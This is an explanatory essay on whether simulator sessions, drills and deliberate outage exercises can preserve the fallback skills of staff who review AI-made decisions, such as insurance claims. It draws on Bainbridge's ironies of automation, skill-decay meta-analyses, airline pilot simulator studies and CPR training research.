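# Simulators, drills and outage exercises as alternatives to routine live review

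## What does routine live review provide that an exercise would have to replace?

Simulator sessions, drills and deliberate outages give practice to people who may have to take over from an automated system. Airlines, nuclear plants and software companies all use them. These methods are now also relevant to offices where AI systems make or prepare decisions and people check the results. One of several reasons organisations give for this checking is that it keeps the checkers able to do the work themselves. An exercise can replace checking only to the extent that it also maintains that ability.

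In July 2025 the insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system of seven AI agents (programs that each carry out one task). One checks the customer's cover, another looks for a weather event that fits the claim, another checks for signs of fraud, and another works out the payment. The last agent writes a summary and passes it to an employee, who makes the payment decision. The claim reaches that employee in under five minutes. Allianz has gone further in German pet insurance, where 49.7% of claims went through with no human involvement in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

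Allianz defends the Australian employee's role on grounds of governance, trust and fairness. Another argument is that the role maintains the employee's fallback skill, the ability to do a task unaided when the automated system fails or is withdrawn. If the agents stopped working in the week of a cyclone, or Allianz withdrew them after finding a fault, thousands of claims would need people who can read a policy, match it to the weather record and spot a false invoice without help. People who go a long time without using a skill tend to lose it, which is called skill decay. In live review, people check or make real decisions, with real consequences, as part of their daily work. On this argument, live review slows skill decay because the checkers keep handling claims.

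Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that organisations often assume human skill will come back by itself when they withdraw an AI system, and then find themselves short of skilled staff, unwritten know-how and confidence in human judgement. The paper is conceptual, and Frimpong concedes that its example of lingering effects at Amazon rests on inference.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model capability in each period as what remains from the previous period plus what new practice and training have begun to add. Suppose that 10% of capability is lost each period and that new training takes four periods to have any effect. Retraining that starts on the day the system fails then comes too late for the first four decisions. An office that needs a capability of 1 throughout must therefore have about 1.372 on that day, because 1.372 × 0.9³ is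 about 1.

They also simulate an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for by weighing its cost against the harm from missed errors. With a weak automated checker, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first breaks down. With a strong checker, it catches 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first breaks down, because human skill adds so little while the checker works that the organisation stops paying for routine practice. These numbers depend on parameters they chose, and rebuilding closes most of the gap within ten periods. The nearest real observation they cite is a fall in what doctors detected unaided after AI arrived in their clinics, but that fall could also reflect changes in effort or in the mix of patients.

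Aviation and nuclear regulators already act on the argument. They set recency rules, which require people to have performed a task within a stated recent period to keep doing the job. They also require qualified staff to complete recurrent training, which is practice and testing at fixed intervals.

The argument does not require the practice to come from live decisions. Gan and Gan accept that simulations or designed exercises may replace routine work if tests show that people learn from them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, want people who oversee AI to do the underlying task regularly without it. The more radical proposal is to let the system decide, drop the routine checking, and spend part of the saved time on exercises, meaning any practice held apart from live decisions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for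 organisations that deploy AI agents, suggests a middle course of reserving a proportion of decisions for people. This is still live work, because real claimants receive those decisions.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), *Ironies of Automation*, is the classic statement of the argument. It is mainly about industrial process plants. Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, either take over or call someone who can.

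Taking over a process requires both manual and mental skill. Experienced operators bring the output smoothly to a new level with few actions, while beginners overshoot and make it swing around the target. Timing and fine control fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

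People also recall knowledge of the process readily only if they use it often. They build it only by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching alone does little. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack. An insurer that hires its claims staff after deploying the agents has the same problem.

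She was also critical of monitoring. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source on which almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, so the operator cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

Her first remedy is live work, with the operator controlling the process by hand for a short time on every shift. She adds that "if this suggestion is laughable then simulator practice must be provided." The skill being taught determines how good the simulator must be. A very primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, and simple pictures can teach some kinds of fault detection. Fast, accurate reactions need a simulator that closely matches the real thing.

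Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, and engineers may not know how the plant would behave even in a fault they can predict. Bainbridge concluded that training should teach general strategies rather than set responses. A trainer can present a rare event that the trainee has never met, and the trainee can practise diagnosing it from the available information. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on training, because their operators get so little experience from daily work.

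The paper is five pages long and argues from earlier studies, with no experiment of its own, but its argument has held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* examines case studies from three fields and concludes that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### What live work supplies

Most obviously, live work gives a claims handler repetition. A storm brings thousands of similar claims, and a training department is unlikely to match that number. An exercise may not need as many, because it can concentrate on rare and difficult cases, while daily work mostly repeats the easy ones.

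Live work also seems to have the advantage of feedback on real outcomes, but only when the outcome reaches the person who made the decision. A handler who pays a false claim may never find out it was false. Allianz has management dashboards that compare AI outputs with actual claim outcomes, but handlers learn from the comparison only if they see it. An exercise built on a test set can give immediate feedback on every case, but a test set can include only cases whose answers are already known.

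Up-to-date knowledge is harder to replace. Policy wordings change, fraudsters change their methods, and the software gets new screens. People who review live claims learn about these changes as they work, whereas an exercise includes only what its designer has noticed. If nobody reviews live claims, the designer has to take new material from the automated system's records, and any errors in them can carry over into the exercise. Gan and Gan leave open whether designed exercises can reproduce the range of cases in routine work, and think each task needs its own assessment.

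People can't build up awareness of the current situation in advance. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A simulator session last month can't give them that feel, though it could train them to catch up quickly. How much this matters depends on whether the work can wait. A pilot has to catch up while the aircraft is flying, whereas a food claim can wait until the next day. Even so, a claims handler who takes over in the middle of a storm needs to know which suburbs lost power and which claims the system has already paid.

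Live work can also prove that the fallback works, but only if people do it unaided. Nemo's reviewers decide from a summary that the agents have prepared, so their record does not show how fast or how well they would decide without one. An exercise that takes the agents away tests that. The UK Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) likewise does not consider an emergency plan reliable until an exercise has shown that it is workable.

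### Does approving AI output count as practice?

The case for live review assumes that reviewers do some of the thinking. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the first tenth of the reviewers' experience and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

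The AI-written code may have improved, since all four of the main agents received updates during 2025 and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of quality. They also did not test whether anyone had lost ability. Still, their data give a reason to doubt that someone who has approved many changes has had much practice at reviewing them.

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) directly tested whether people learn when an AI helps them decide. Participants looked at pairs of meals and chose which held more of a given nutrient. Each nutrition fact came up three times, first to test what the person already knew, then with some form of help, and finally to test what they had learned. A simulated AI recommendation with an explanation improved the immediate choice, but people learned nothing from it, even when they made their own choice before seeing it. They did learn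 when the system gave only an explanation and left the decision to them, and a repeat of that experiment with 300 people confirmed this. The participants were newcomers learning facts about food, so applying these results to experts trying to maintain an old skill is partly guesswork.

One common remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, as does *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software. Judging by the nutrition results, though, that step may not teach reviewers anything they do not already know. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends scheduled unaided practice, and treats an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate as someone who is not reviewing.

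Planting errors in live work might make review better practice for reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes slipping known-bad outputs into the approval queue and measuring whether reviewers catch them, which amounts to a small exercise within live work. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Reviewers may be more accepting if they know that their managers plant some of the errors. A fair comparison would set exercises against the live review that an office actually gets, which may be much less thorough than its procedures describe.

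### The kinds of exercise

FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, divides exercises into those in which people discuss a response and those in which they carry one out. Simulators and deliberate outages extend that range. In rough order of realism, a claims office could choose among these:

- In a tabletop exercise, staff sit together and talk through an imagined emergency, such as losing the claims agents during a cyclone. More advanced versions feed in scripted messages that change the story as it goes along.
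- In a simulator session, people perform the task itself on a copy of the equipment. Claims staff might work through invented claims on a replica of their system, with the agents missing.
- In an announced drill, staff carry out one real function, such as moving to manual processing, on a date they know. US nuclear emergency exercises give this kind of notice, with dates set many months ahead, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness (or Pretending)*.
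- An unannounced drill removes the warning. LabCE's *Announced and unannounced emergency exercises*, a training page for laboratory staff, recommends announced exercises for teaching people what to do and unannounced ones for testing whether they are ready.
- In an outage exercise, managers deliberately disable part of the real system to see how the rest of it, and its staff, respond. Software engineers run chaos experiments and game days along these lines, and a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, *Ironies of automation* (2020), presents them as a present-day way to give operators experience. Real customers may feel the effects, which puts this kind of exercise on the border of live work.

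The order is only rough, because a good simulator can reproduce a disaster that nobody would cause on purpose. Effort tends to rise with realism. In FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises*, seminars take the least planning and training time, and full-scale exercises, which may send real people and equipment to a site, take the most. The Cabinet Office advises that exercises should support other forms of training, not replace them. Its guidance is for civil emergencies, where participants ideally arrive already trained for their roles. A claims office that gave up live review would have to provide that training some other way.

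Whether any of these exercises can replace live review depends on the resources it takes, its realism and its transfer. The resources include staff time, planning and equipment. These, along with any real work that the exercise delays or spoils, have to be weighed against the effort of checking every day. Realism, or fidelity, is how closely the exercise matches the real task in equipment, behaviour, information and pressure. More realism is not always worth the extra effort, and the Cabinet Office accepts a scenario that participants find sensible, as long as it tests the right decisions and behaviours. Transfer is the effect of the practice on performance in the real task. It can be negative, as when a habit that works in the simulator makes real performance worse. Transfer matters most of the three and is the hardest to measure, because the failures that would reveal it are rare.

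## How quickly do unused skills fade, and how often must they be practised?

How quickly skills fade determines how often staff need exercises. If claims handlers could stop assessing claims for a year and come back nearly as good as before, one exercise a year would be enough. If they lost half their skill in a month, they would need so many exercises that dropping live review would save little.

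Researchers measure decay by testing people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. They usually express the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores vary from person to person. Someone who starts in the middle of a newly trained group and loses one standard deviation would then score below about 84% of that group's end-of-training scores.

### What the pooled experiments found

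The best-known estimates come from Arthur and colleagues (1998), who carried out a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies. They gathered 189 results from 53 articles. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, sets out 178 of them by length of disuse:

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
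| Less than 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

Losses were larger overall after longer gaps, but the averages do not rise steadily. People who had gone two weeks without practice seem to have lost more than people who had gone two months. Skills do not recover by themselves, so the likely reason is that each row covers different tasks and people. The rows for long gaps, which matter most for a fallback skill, are also based on very few results.

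Performance fell more on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (1.15 standard deviations), than on physical ones (0.75). It also fell more when researchers scored accuracy (1.02) than when they scored speed (0.33). Assessing an insurance claim is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters, so on these figures it is among the skills that fade fastest.

In *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), Tatel and Ackerman revisited the question with far more evidence, drawing on 1,344 results from 457 reports. They estimated a monthly rate of loss instead of sorting gaps in practice into bands. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, while speed and scores that mix the two fell by 0.06. People who did not use a skill lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed scores.

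The early loss was much smaller in the newer work. In the dissertation, Tatel repeated the 1998 analysis on studies from the same period, but kept only procedural skills, meaning learned actions that involve movement. Accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations in gaps of a week or less, compared with about 1 in the analysis by Arthur and colleagues. The difference may partly be due to the older collection including tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget quickly. Both analyses found a large loss after longer gaps.

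The new figures cover only procedural skills, which also limits what a claims office can learn from them. Tatel's definition includes inserting a breathing tube or flying a drone, but excludes tasks without a significant element of movement, such as visual search. It would also exclude reading a policy and spotting a false invoice. The half-life of 6.5 months therefore doesn't measure how quickly claims skills fade, and the 1998 comparison suggests that mental skills may fade faster. However, Tatel found that people kept real-world skills better than artificial laboratory ones, and complex skills somewhat better than simple ones, so claims handlers may retain their skills relatively well.

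Both analyses may also understate the loss, because a test usually consists of several attempts and people start relearning on the first. If a researcher reports only the average, better later attempts raise the score above that of the first attempt. Of the 1,352 results Tatel coded, 378 showed people doing better after the gap than before it, mostly when the gap was a week or less.

Fast relearning helps when the work can wait. In early twentieth-century experiments on typing and juggling, people did worse after months or years without practice but regained the skill in less time than they had taken to learn it. A claims handler who is slow and uncertain on the first morning back may be competent by the afternoon, with some payments delayed or wrong in the meantime. Someone giving cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) has no time to relearn, because the first chest compressions may decide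 whether the patient lives.

### Pilots after four months away

Flying combines skills that fade at different rates. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer taught two groups to fly on instruments in a Link Trainer, an early flight simulator. One group had five training trials and the other had ten. The researchers tested both groups again after four months without practice.

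Both groups retained their control of the aircraft better than their memory of procedures, according to Gawron (2019) in *The Doing*, a review of research on skill retention. Performance declined more on emergency procedures and those carried out in a static situation than on procedures carried out while the aircraft was manoeuvring. The group with ten trials did better throughout, including on the first attempt after the gap. Hand-eye skills lasted surprisingly well once thoroughly learned, but the mental skills of recalling steps, picturing the aircraft's position and noticing abnormalities needed more frequent practice, however well people had learned them.

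American flying rules follow a similar pattern. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers. The limit is six months for flying on instruments, which demands more mental work.

Sitterley and Berge (1972) found the same order of loss when they tested people on controlling a simulated spacecraft from launch to orbit after gaps of one to six months. Performance on procedures had deteriorated strongly after one month and got sharply worse at four, while continuous control held up fairly well for three months. One warm-up session improved the lost control skill, and five restored it.

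In *Degradation of Learned Skills*, a review written for NASA, Gardlin and Sitterley (1972) attributed most of the difference in retention between movement and procedural tasks to how well the tasks are organised, and rejected the idea that they are two distinct kinds. When someone keeps a moving pointer on a target, each moment leads into the next, whereas a list of switch settings may have no pattern to help memory. On this view, staff should remember a claims procedure longer if there is a reason for the order of its steps than if they learned it as an arbitrary sequence of screens. Gardlin and Sitterley thought researchers agreed on only two influences on retention, the amount of original training and the length of the gap.

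### Losing a skill while working beside automation

The people in these experiments stopped doing the task altogether, whereas a reviewer of AI decisions still sees cases every day and may feel well practised. Airline pilots are in a similar position, since they fly constantly but leave much of the flying to automation. Gan and Gan cite simulator evidence that these pilots keep their control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires.

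The experiment behind that statement, published in 2014, tested sixteen working 747 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. They averaged 17,844 flying hours, including 623 in the previous year, so they were flying regularly. Each flew with a copilot who carried out routine requests but volunteered no help.

The researchers first tested hand flying in three conditions. In one, the autopilot flew the aircraft and the autothrottle set engine power. In another, the pilot moved the controls but followed a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. In the third, the pilot flew from the basic instruments, without the autopilot or flight director. A flight management computer held the route in all three.

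Pilots' hand flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. Pilots arriving at the airport without autopilot or flight director left their assigned course in 2% of cases, missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in 10%, and missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 15%. With the autopilot on, the figures were 0%, 2% and 8%. Pilots did worst in the busy moments when they abandoned a landing and climbed away, with speed errors reaching 38% in one of the two hand-flown conditions. Most of the 16 pilots said they sometimes practised with the autopilot off, but only two ever switched off the flight director as well.

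The researchers then took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts. All of them had learned to do this in their original training, but none still practised it. Of the 16 pilots, 15 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 flew to it without difficulty, but they had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning it. Four read out an altitude from the chart and then did not descend to it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors.

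Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and introduced three of them. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not follow it up. When one altimeter began to lag, 69% checked it against the others and 75% strayed from their altitude. When a heading indicator drifted, 63% cross-checked it and 56% identified the fault. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off four or more times. A reviewer who senses that a claim is odd but approves it anyway makes a similar mistake.

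The pilots who said they sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their recurrent training handled these faults no better than the rest. The researchers suspected that the training repeated a few familiar failures, in which case more frequent such sessions would not have helped.

Except during the faults, an experimenter asked the pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the immediate task, the flight more generally, or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 6.9% of the time with neither autopilot nor flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). Mind wandering was not significantly correlated with errors in hand flying.

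The researchers thought people might keep their mental skills by closely following what the automation does, and lose them by letting it run unwatched. If they are right, live review is valuable practice when reviewers pay attention but does little for their skills otherwise. The evidence is only suggestive, because the sample was just sixteen pilots and a correlation cannot show whether inattention caused the poor navigation or weaker navigators found it harder to stay interested. The experiment found that skills were weak, but any decline has to be inferred because nobody had tested the same pilots before their years with automation.

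Manual skills can fade too. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) found that airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard for their own licence. *Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 airline pilots, found that recent flying predicted the quality of a hand-flown approach better than total experience did.

Colonoscopy is an example closer to reviewing cases. The doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after clinics introduced it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after, as Gan and Gan report. That is a relative fall of about a fifth, although the doctors were still doing the procedure.

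The comparison measures how well doctors work without AI, which is what an office planning for an AI outage needs to know. But it was observational. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so changes in effort or in the mix of patients could also explain the fall. Even if AI caused the whole fall, a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether doctors lost an ability or a habit of looking carefully. Doctors would need practice to regain a lost ability, but a lost habit might return as soon as they knew they were working without AI. Randomly assigning some doctors to regular unaided sessions, and testing all of them at intervals, would help answer these questions.

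### How often to practise

CPR offers good evidence on how quickly unused skills fade, because many people learn it, few use it often, and a training dummy can measure performance. These skills deteriorate within weeks to months of training, according to *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, and many health workers who have met their training requirements still cannot perform CPR well. Tatel cites a test of first aid and basic life support that only 5% of medical students passed two years after qualifying.

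*Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2018) randomly assigned people to train every month, every three months, every six months or once a year, and measured their CPR after a year. Each session involved repeated two-minute attempts with visual feedback and spoken coaching. Those who trained monthly ended with significantly better skills than the other groups. They also had several times as many sessions as people who trained once or twice a year, so the trial shows the benefit of more practice as well as of shorter gaps. It does not show that a fixed number of hours works better when split into shorter sessions.

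How often a skill must be practised depends on how fast it fades and on the lowest level the organisation will accept. If, to use invented numbers, a skill starts at 100 and loses 10% of what remains each month without practice, its level after *n* months is 100 × 0.9ⁿ. That gives 90 after one month, 81 after two, 72.9 after three and 65.6 after four. If the organisation wants nobody below 70, it must arrange practice every three months.

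The invented rate is close to a measured one, at least for the first months. By Tatel's estimates for accuracy, people keep 68% of what they gained in training after three months, 52% after six, 36% after nine and 20% after a year. At the invented rate, they would keep 72.9%, 53.1%, 38.7% and 28.2%. A constant percentage loss slows over time, whereas a straight line fits the pooled experiments about as well as any believable curve. For a quarterly schedule, the difference between the two is small.

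The required practice frequency depends heavily on the assumptions. If the skill fades by 5% a month, it stays above 70 for six months, but at 20% it needs monthly practice. The calculation also assumes that each exercise restores the skill to 100. If a short exercise restores it only to 90, a 10% monthly loss reduces it to 72.9 after two months and 65.6 after three, so quarterly practice is not enough. Keeping the skill above the minimum throughout a long outage also requires the kind of reserve that Gan and Gan calculate.

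An average rate can also hide a team member whose skill fades faster. If the average loss is 10% a month but one person loses 15%, that person is at 61.4 after three months, well below the floor, although the team as a whole appears safe. When one person may have to do a task alone, the practice schedule should be based on the team member who loses skill fastest.

Skills fade at widely varying rates. In Tatel's analysis, the length of time without practice accounted for only about 14% of the variation between results for accuracy. Initial training explains some of the rest. Gawron describes a simulated space mission in which people who had practised 60 times lost twice as much skill as people who had practised 120 times. But extra training does not protect a skill for ever. In an older experiment on tracking a target, after two years, people who had practised for eight hours did no better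 than people who had practised for one.

Natural ability also affects how well people retain a skill. When high-school students returned to a balancing task after two weeks, those with good balance had improved and the others had got worse. Some skills barely fade in the time it takes others to decline sharply. Trainees who had learned an industrial painting process with 83 steps in a fixed order showed no significant loss after 70 days.

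Occasional use between formal sessions seems to slow the decline. Tatel found that accuracy declined by 0.06 standard deviations less per month when people had even infrequent chances to perform the task, and an earlier test could count as one of those chances. The study found no clear benefit for speed. In a claims office, a short monthly test on a few unaided cases would both measure the skill and help to preserve it.

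Two old military studies in Gawron's review support different conclusions about whether such top-ups can match daily work. Caines and Danoff (1967) compared pilots whose job was flying with pilots who flew only to maintain their proficiency. The second group had more weaknesses, from take-off to landing, especially among pilots who had flown this way for two years or longer. They were weakest at tasks that required handling a lot of information while controlling the aircraft. Wright (1973) surveyed Army aviators and concluded that it would be cheaper and more effective to excuse them from flying and retrain them when needed. That conclusion is based on what the aviators reported, and it suits a service that has time to retrain people before sending them out. Pilots in another study needed only 1.5 to 2.5 hours of flight instruction, plus some classroom time, to regain their proficiency after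 years of little use of the skill.

An office can measure how quickly its own staff lose skills instead of relying on rates for pilots or nurses. It can follow Tatel's advice on research design by testing one group after a month without practice and a different group after six months, because anyone tested twice has had extra practice by the second test. It should report the score on the first few cases separately from the average, since people would decide those cases before they had warmed up.

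## Does simulator training keep airline pilots able to fly by hand?

Airlines send their pilots back to the simulator throughout their careers, partly so that they can take over when the automation disconnects, as it did on Air France flight 447 in 2009. Between sessions, pilots get little practice at flying by hand. On average they do it for only a small part of each flight, usually take-off and landing, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's recommendations in *Flightpath Management* (2022).

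Even take-off may become automatic. Daleo (2026), in *Brazil Certifies Embraer’s Auto Takeoff System for E195-E2*, reports that Brazil's aviation regulator has approved automatic take-off for that aircraft, which Embraer expects to be the first airliner to have it. If other manufacturers follow, simulators will have to supply more of pilots' hand-flying practice.

### Inside a recurrent simulator session

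An airline simulator copies the cockpit of one type of aircraft, and the most advanced kind adds a 180-degree view outside. Many European airlines organise recurrent training in modules, each a set of simulator sessions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/2036* (2020) specifies what a module contains.

The instructor first briefs the crew, including on any differences between the simulator and the airline's own aircraft. The crew then fly a complete trip in real time, like one they would fly for the airline, with at least one event that tests how they cope. The instructor uses this flight to assess each pilot and work out what they need to practise.

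Pilots then practise set manoeuvres until they reach the required standard. One is the go-around, in which they abandon a landing and climb away. British guidance, in UK CAA's *AMC2 ORO.FC.232 EBT programme assessment and training topics*, includes several versions, such as starting the climb at the height where pilots must decide whether to land, or just before touchdown. The instructor can sit in one of the pilots' seats to demonstrate a technique, or to do something that the other pilot has to step in and correct.

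The crew also fly another simulated trip, this time for training, so that they can work on the weaknesses that the first one revealed.

Instructors grade pilots on nine competencies, each on a scale of 1 to 5, according to a presentation by EASA (2021), the European Union's aviation safety agency. Flying the aircraft by hand is only one of the nine, alongside others such as communication, decision-making and managing workload. Airlines must check that different instructors give similar grades for similar performance. Pilots complete the module only when they reach an acceptable level in every competency the instructor observed, and the airline must not let anyone below the minimum continue normal flights.

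In the United States, the FAA requires pilots to practise several exercises by hand, including a take-off and an approach with a simulated engine failure, recovery from a stall and from a bounced landing, and flight with unreliable airspeed readings.

How often pilots do this depends on where they work. A US captain needs a proficiency check, which is a formal flying test, every 12 months, and must have completed either a proficiency check or an approved simulator course within the past six months, under the rule reproduced in LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*. Pilots on Europe's traditional system take two proficiency checks a year and one line check, in which an examiner watches them on an ordinary flight, according to EASA's *AMC7 ORO.FC232 EBT programme assessment and training topics*. Under the British version of these rules, training should cover every major system failure over three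 years, according to UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*.

Regulators use simulators and live flying for different purposes. According to the UK CAA's *GM1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, line checks and recent-experience requirements cover normal flying, while the other checks mainly prepare crews for emergencies. Regulators therefore rely on daily work to maintain pilots' ordinary handling skills, which leaves a gap for pilots who do very little handling at work.

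### Choosing exercises from operational data

European airlines may replace the two yearly proficiency checks with evidence-based training, the source of the modules described above. Each airline spreads at least six modules over three years, and each pilot completes two every 12 months, at least three months apart. Evidence-based training assesses broader abilities than the older approach, in which examiners tested pilots on individual events and manoeuvres. The European Commission wants it to leave more time for learning and less for formal testing.

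The evidence comes from a large study of how flights go wrong, based on accident investigations, training records, and data from airlines, manufacturers and regulators. The study ranks the threats and errors that most need attention for each generation of aircraft. A table based on this ranking sets the training topics and how often each must come up. Pilots of the newest generation of jets, for example, practise a go-around in every module. Airlines then use their own safety records to adapt the scenarios to the routes and conditions their crews face.

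No programme can include every malfunction, so the rules group malfunctions by what makes them hard. Some need an immediate response, some are complex, and others make the aircraft harder to control, disable instruments, or have consequences the crew must manage for the rest of the flight. Each pilot must face at least one malfunction of each kind, at intervals set out in the table. A pilot who handles one well gets credit for the others that share its characteristics.

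This is close to Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies instead of set responses, but it depends on skill carrying over from one malfunction to another. The NASA experiment with 747 pilots gives some reason to doubt that it does, because rehearsing instrument faults brought no visible benefit.

Operational data may also be a poor measure of declining manual skills. If an airline's pilots rarely disconnect the autopilot, its records will include little hand flying and therefore little evidence of decline. The airline may discover the problem only when a pilot has to fly by hand.

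### Three take-offs and landings in 90 days

US airline pilots must also meet a recency rule, 14 CFR 121.439. Under the July 2026 text in eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, nobody may serve as a required pilot on a type of aircraft without having made at least three take-offs and landings in that type within the past 90 days. These may be made in a simulator that is approved for take-offs and landings and rated Level B or higher on a scale from A to D.

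Pilots who miss the deadline can also regain their recency in the simulator, by making three take-offs and landings supervised by a check pilot. These must include a take-off on which the most critical engine fails, an instrument approach in the poorest conditions the airline may land in, and a landing to a full stop. The crew must treat it as a real flight and may not reset the simulator to the start of an approach. The check pilot can require further manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient.

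Relief pilots, who let colleagues rest on long international flights, have always done this routinely, according to FLYING Magazine's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*. During the pandemic, many domestic pilots did too.

The recency rule alone would let a pilot stay current indefinitely without landing a real aircraft. It also sets no minimum amount of hand flying between take-off and landing.

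### Long-haul captains and short-haul first officers

The best evidence on whether simulator sessions can make up for a lack of live flying comes from pilots at the same airline, some of whom land far more often than others. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, tested 57 pilots from a major European airline. They compared captains on the long-haul Airbus A340 with first officers (second-in-command pilots) on the short-haul A320. Because the most skilled pilots tend to volunteer for such experiments, they selected pilots at random, and the airline put the test on their work schedules. Two volunteers replaced captains who had reported sick.

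Each pilot came to the simulator at night, in uniform, and took over after a rest break, 25 minutes before landing at Munich. A colleague working with the researchers sat in the other seat and cooperated but took no initiative. The crew had to abandon their first approach. Before the second, the researchers disabled the autopilot, and the pilot had to land without it or the flight director.

The pilot still had the instrument landing system, whose radio beams mark the runway's centreline and the correct descent path. A cockpit display shows how far the aircraft has strayed from each, in units called dots. To meet the licensing standard, a pilot must stay within one dot of both.

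| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots tested | 27 | 30 |
| Average age | 50.4 | 30.4 |
| Average years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Average total flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average landings in past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Simulator events a year | 4 | 4 |
| Pilots who broke an approach limit | 7 (25.9%) | 2 (6.7%) |

The captains had more than four times as many flying hours but flew the approach less accurately. At 3.4 landings a month, they would make about ten in 90 days, three times what the US recency rule requires. Even so, about a quarter of them would have failed a licence test on this approach.

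Nine failures are too few to prove much by themselves. If the two groups had been equally likely to fail, chance would have produced a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time. The recordings of the whole approach provide much stronger evidence. On a measure that gives extra weight to large errors, the captains strayed 2.5 times as far from the centreline as the first officers and 2.3 times as far from the descent path. Differences that large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

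The cause of the gap is harder to identify. The captains were 20 years older, held a different rank and had left flight school much longer ago. They also flew a different aircraft, the A340, which is more than four times as heavy. Haslbeck and colleagues point out that the A340's larger control surfaces let it respond at a similar rate, and that its weight may even help in gusty wind. All the pilots also have to meet the same limits in either aircraft.

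Their simulator training also differed. Everyone had four events a year, but in the last two before the test the captains had practised command decisions more, while the first officers had reportedly practised flying by hand. The captains may therefore have had less recent hand flying in the simulator as well as on real flights. Haslbeck and colleagues still attribute the gap to everyday flying, because over a longer period training normally covers the same material for both groups. That is plausible, but two events span about half a year, long enough for an unpractised skill to fade.

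The 2016 follow-up, *Flying the Needles*, controlled for rank and, to a large extent, age. It tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups of about equal size: long-haul captains, long-haul first officers, short-haul captains and short-haul first officers. Fleet predicted performance best, and the long-haul pilots did worse. If age or rank had explained the earlier result, captains should have done worse than first officers in both fleets. Recent practice also predicted performance better than time since flight school did.

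However, the airline had not assigned pilots to fleets at random, and long-haul pilots still fly larger aircraft. The comparison therefore cannot fully separate the effect of landing less often from the effects of differences between the aircraft or the pilots.

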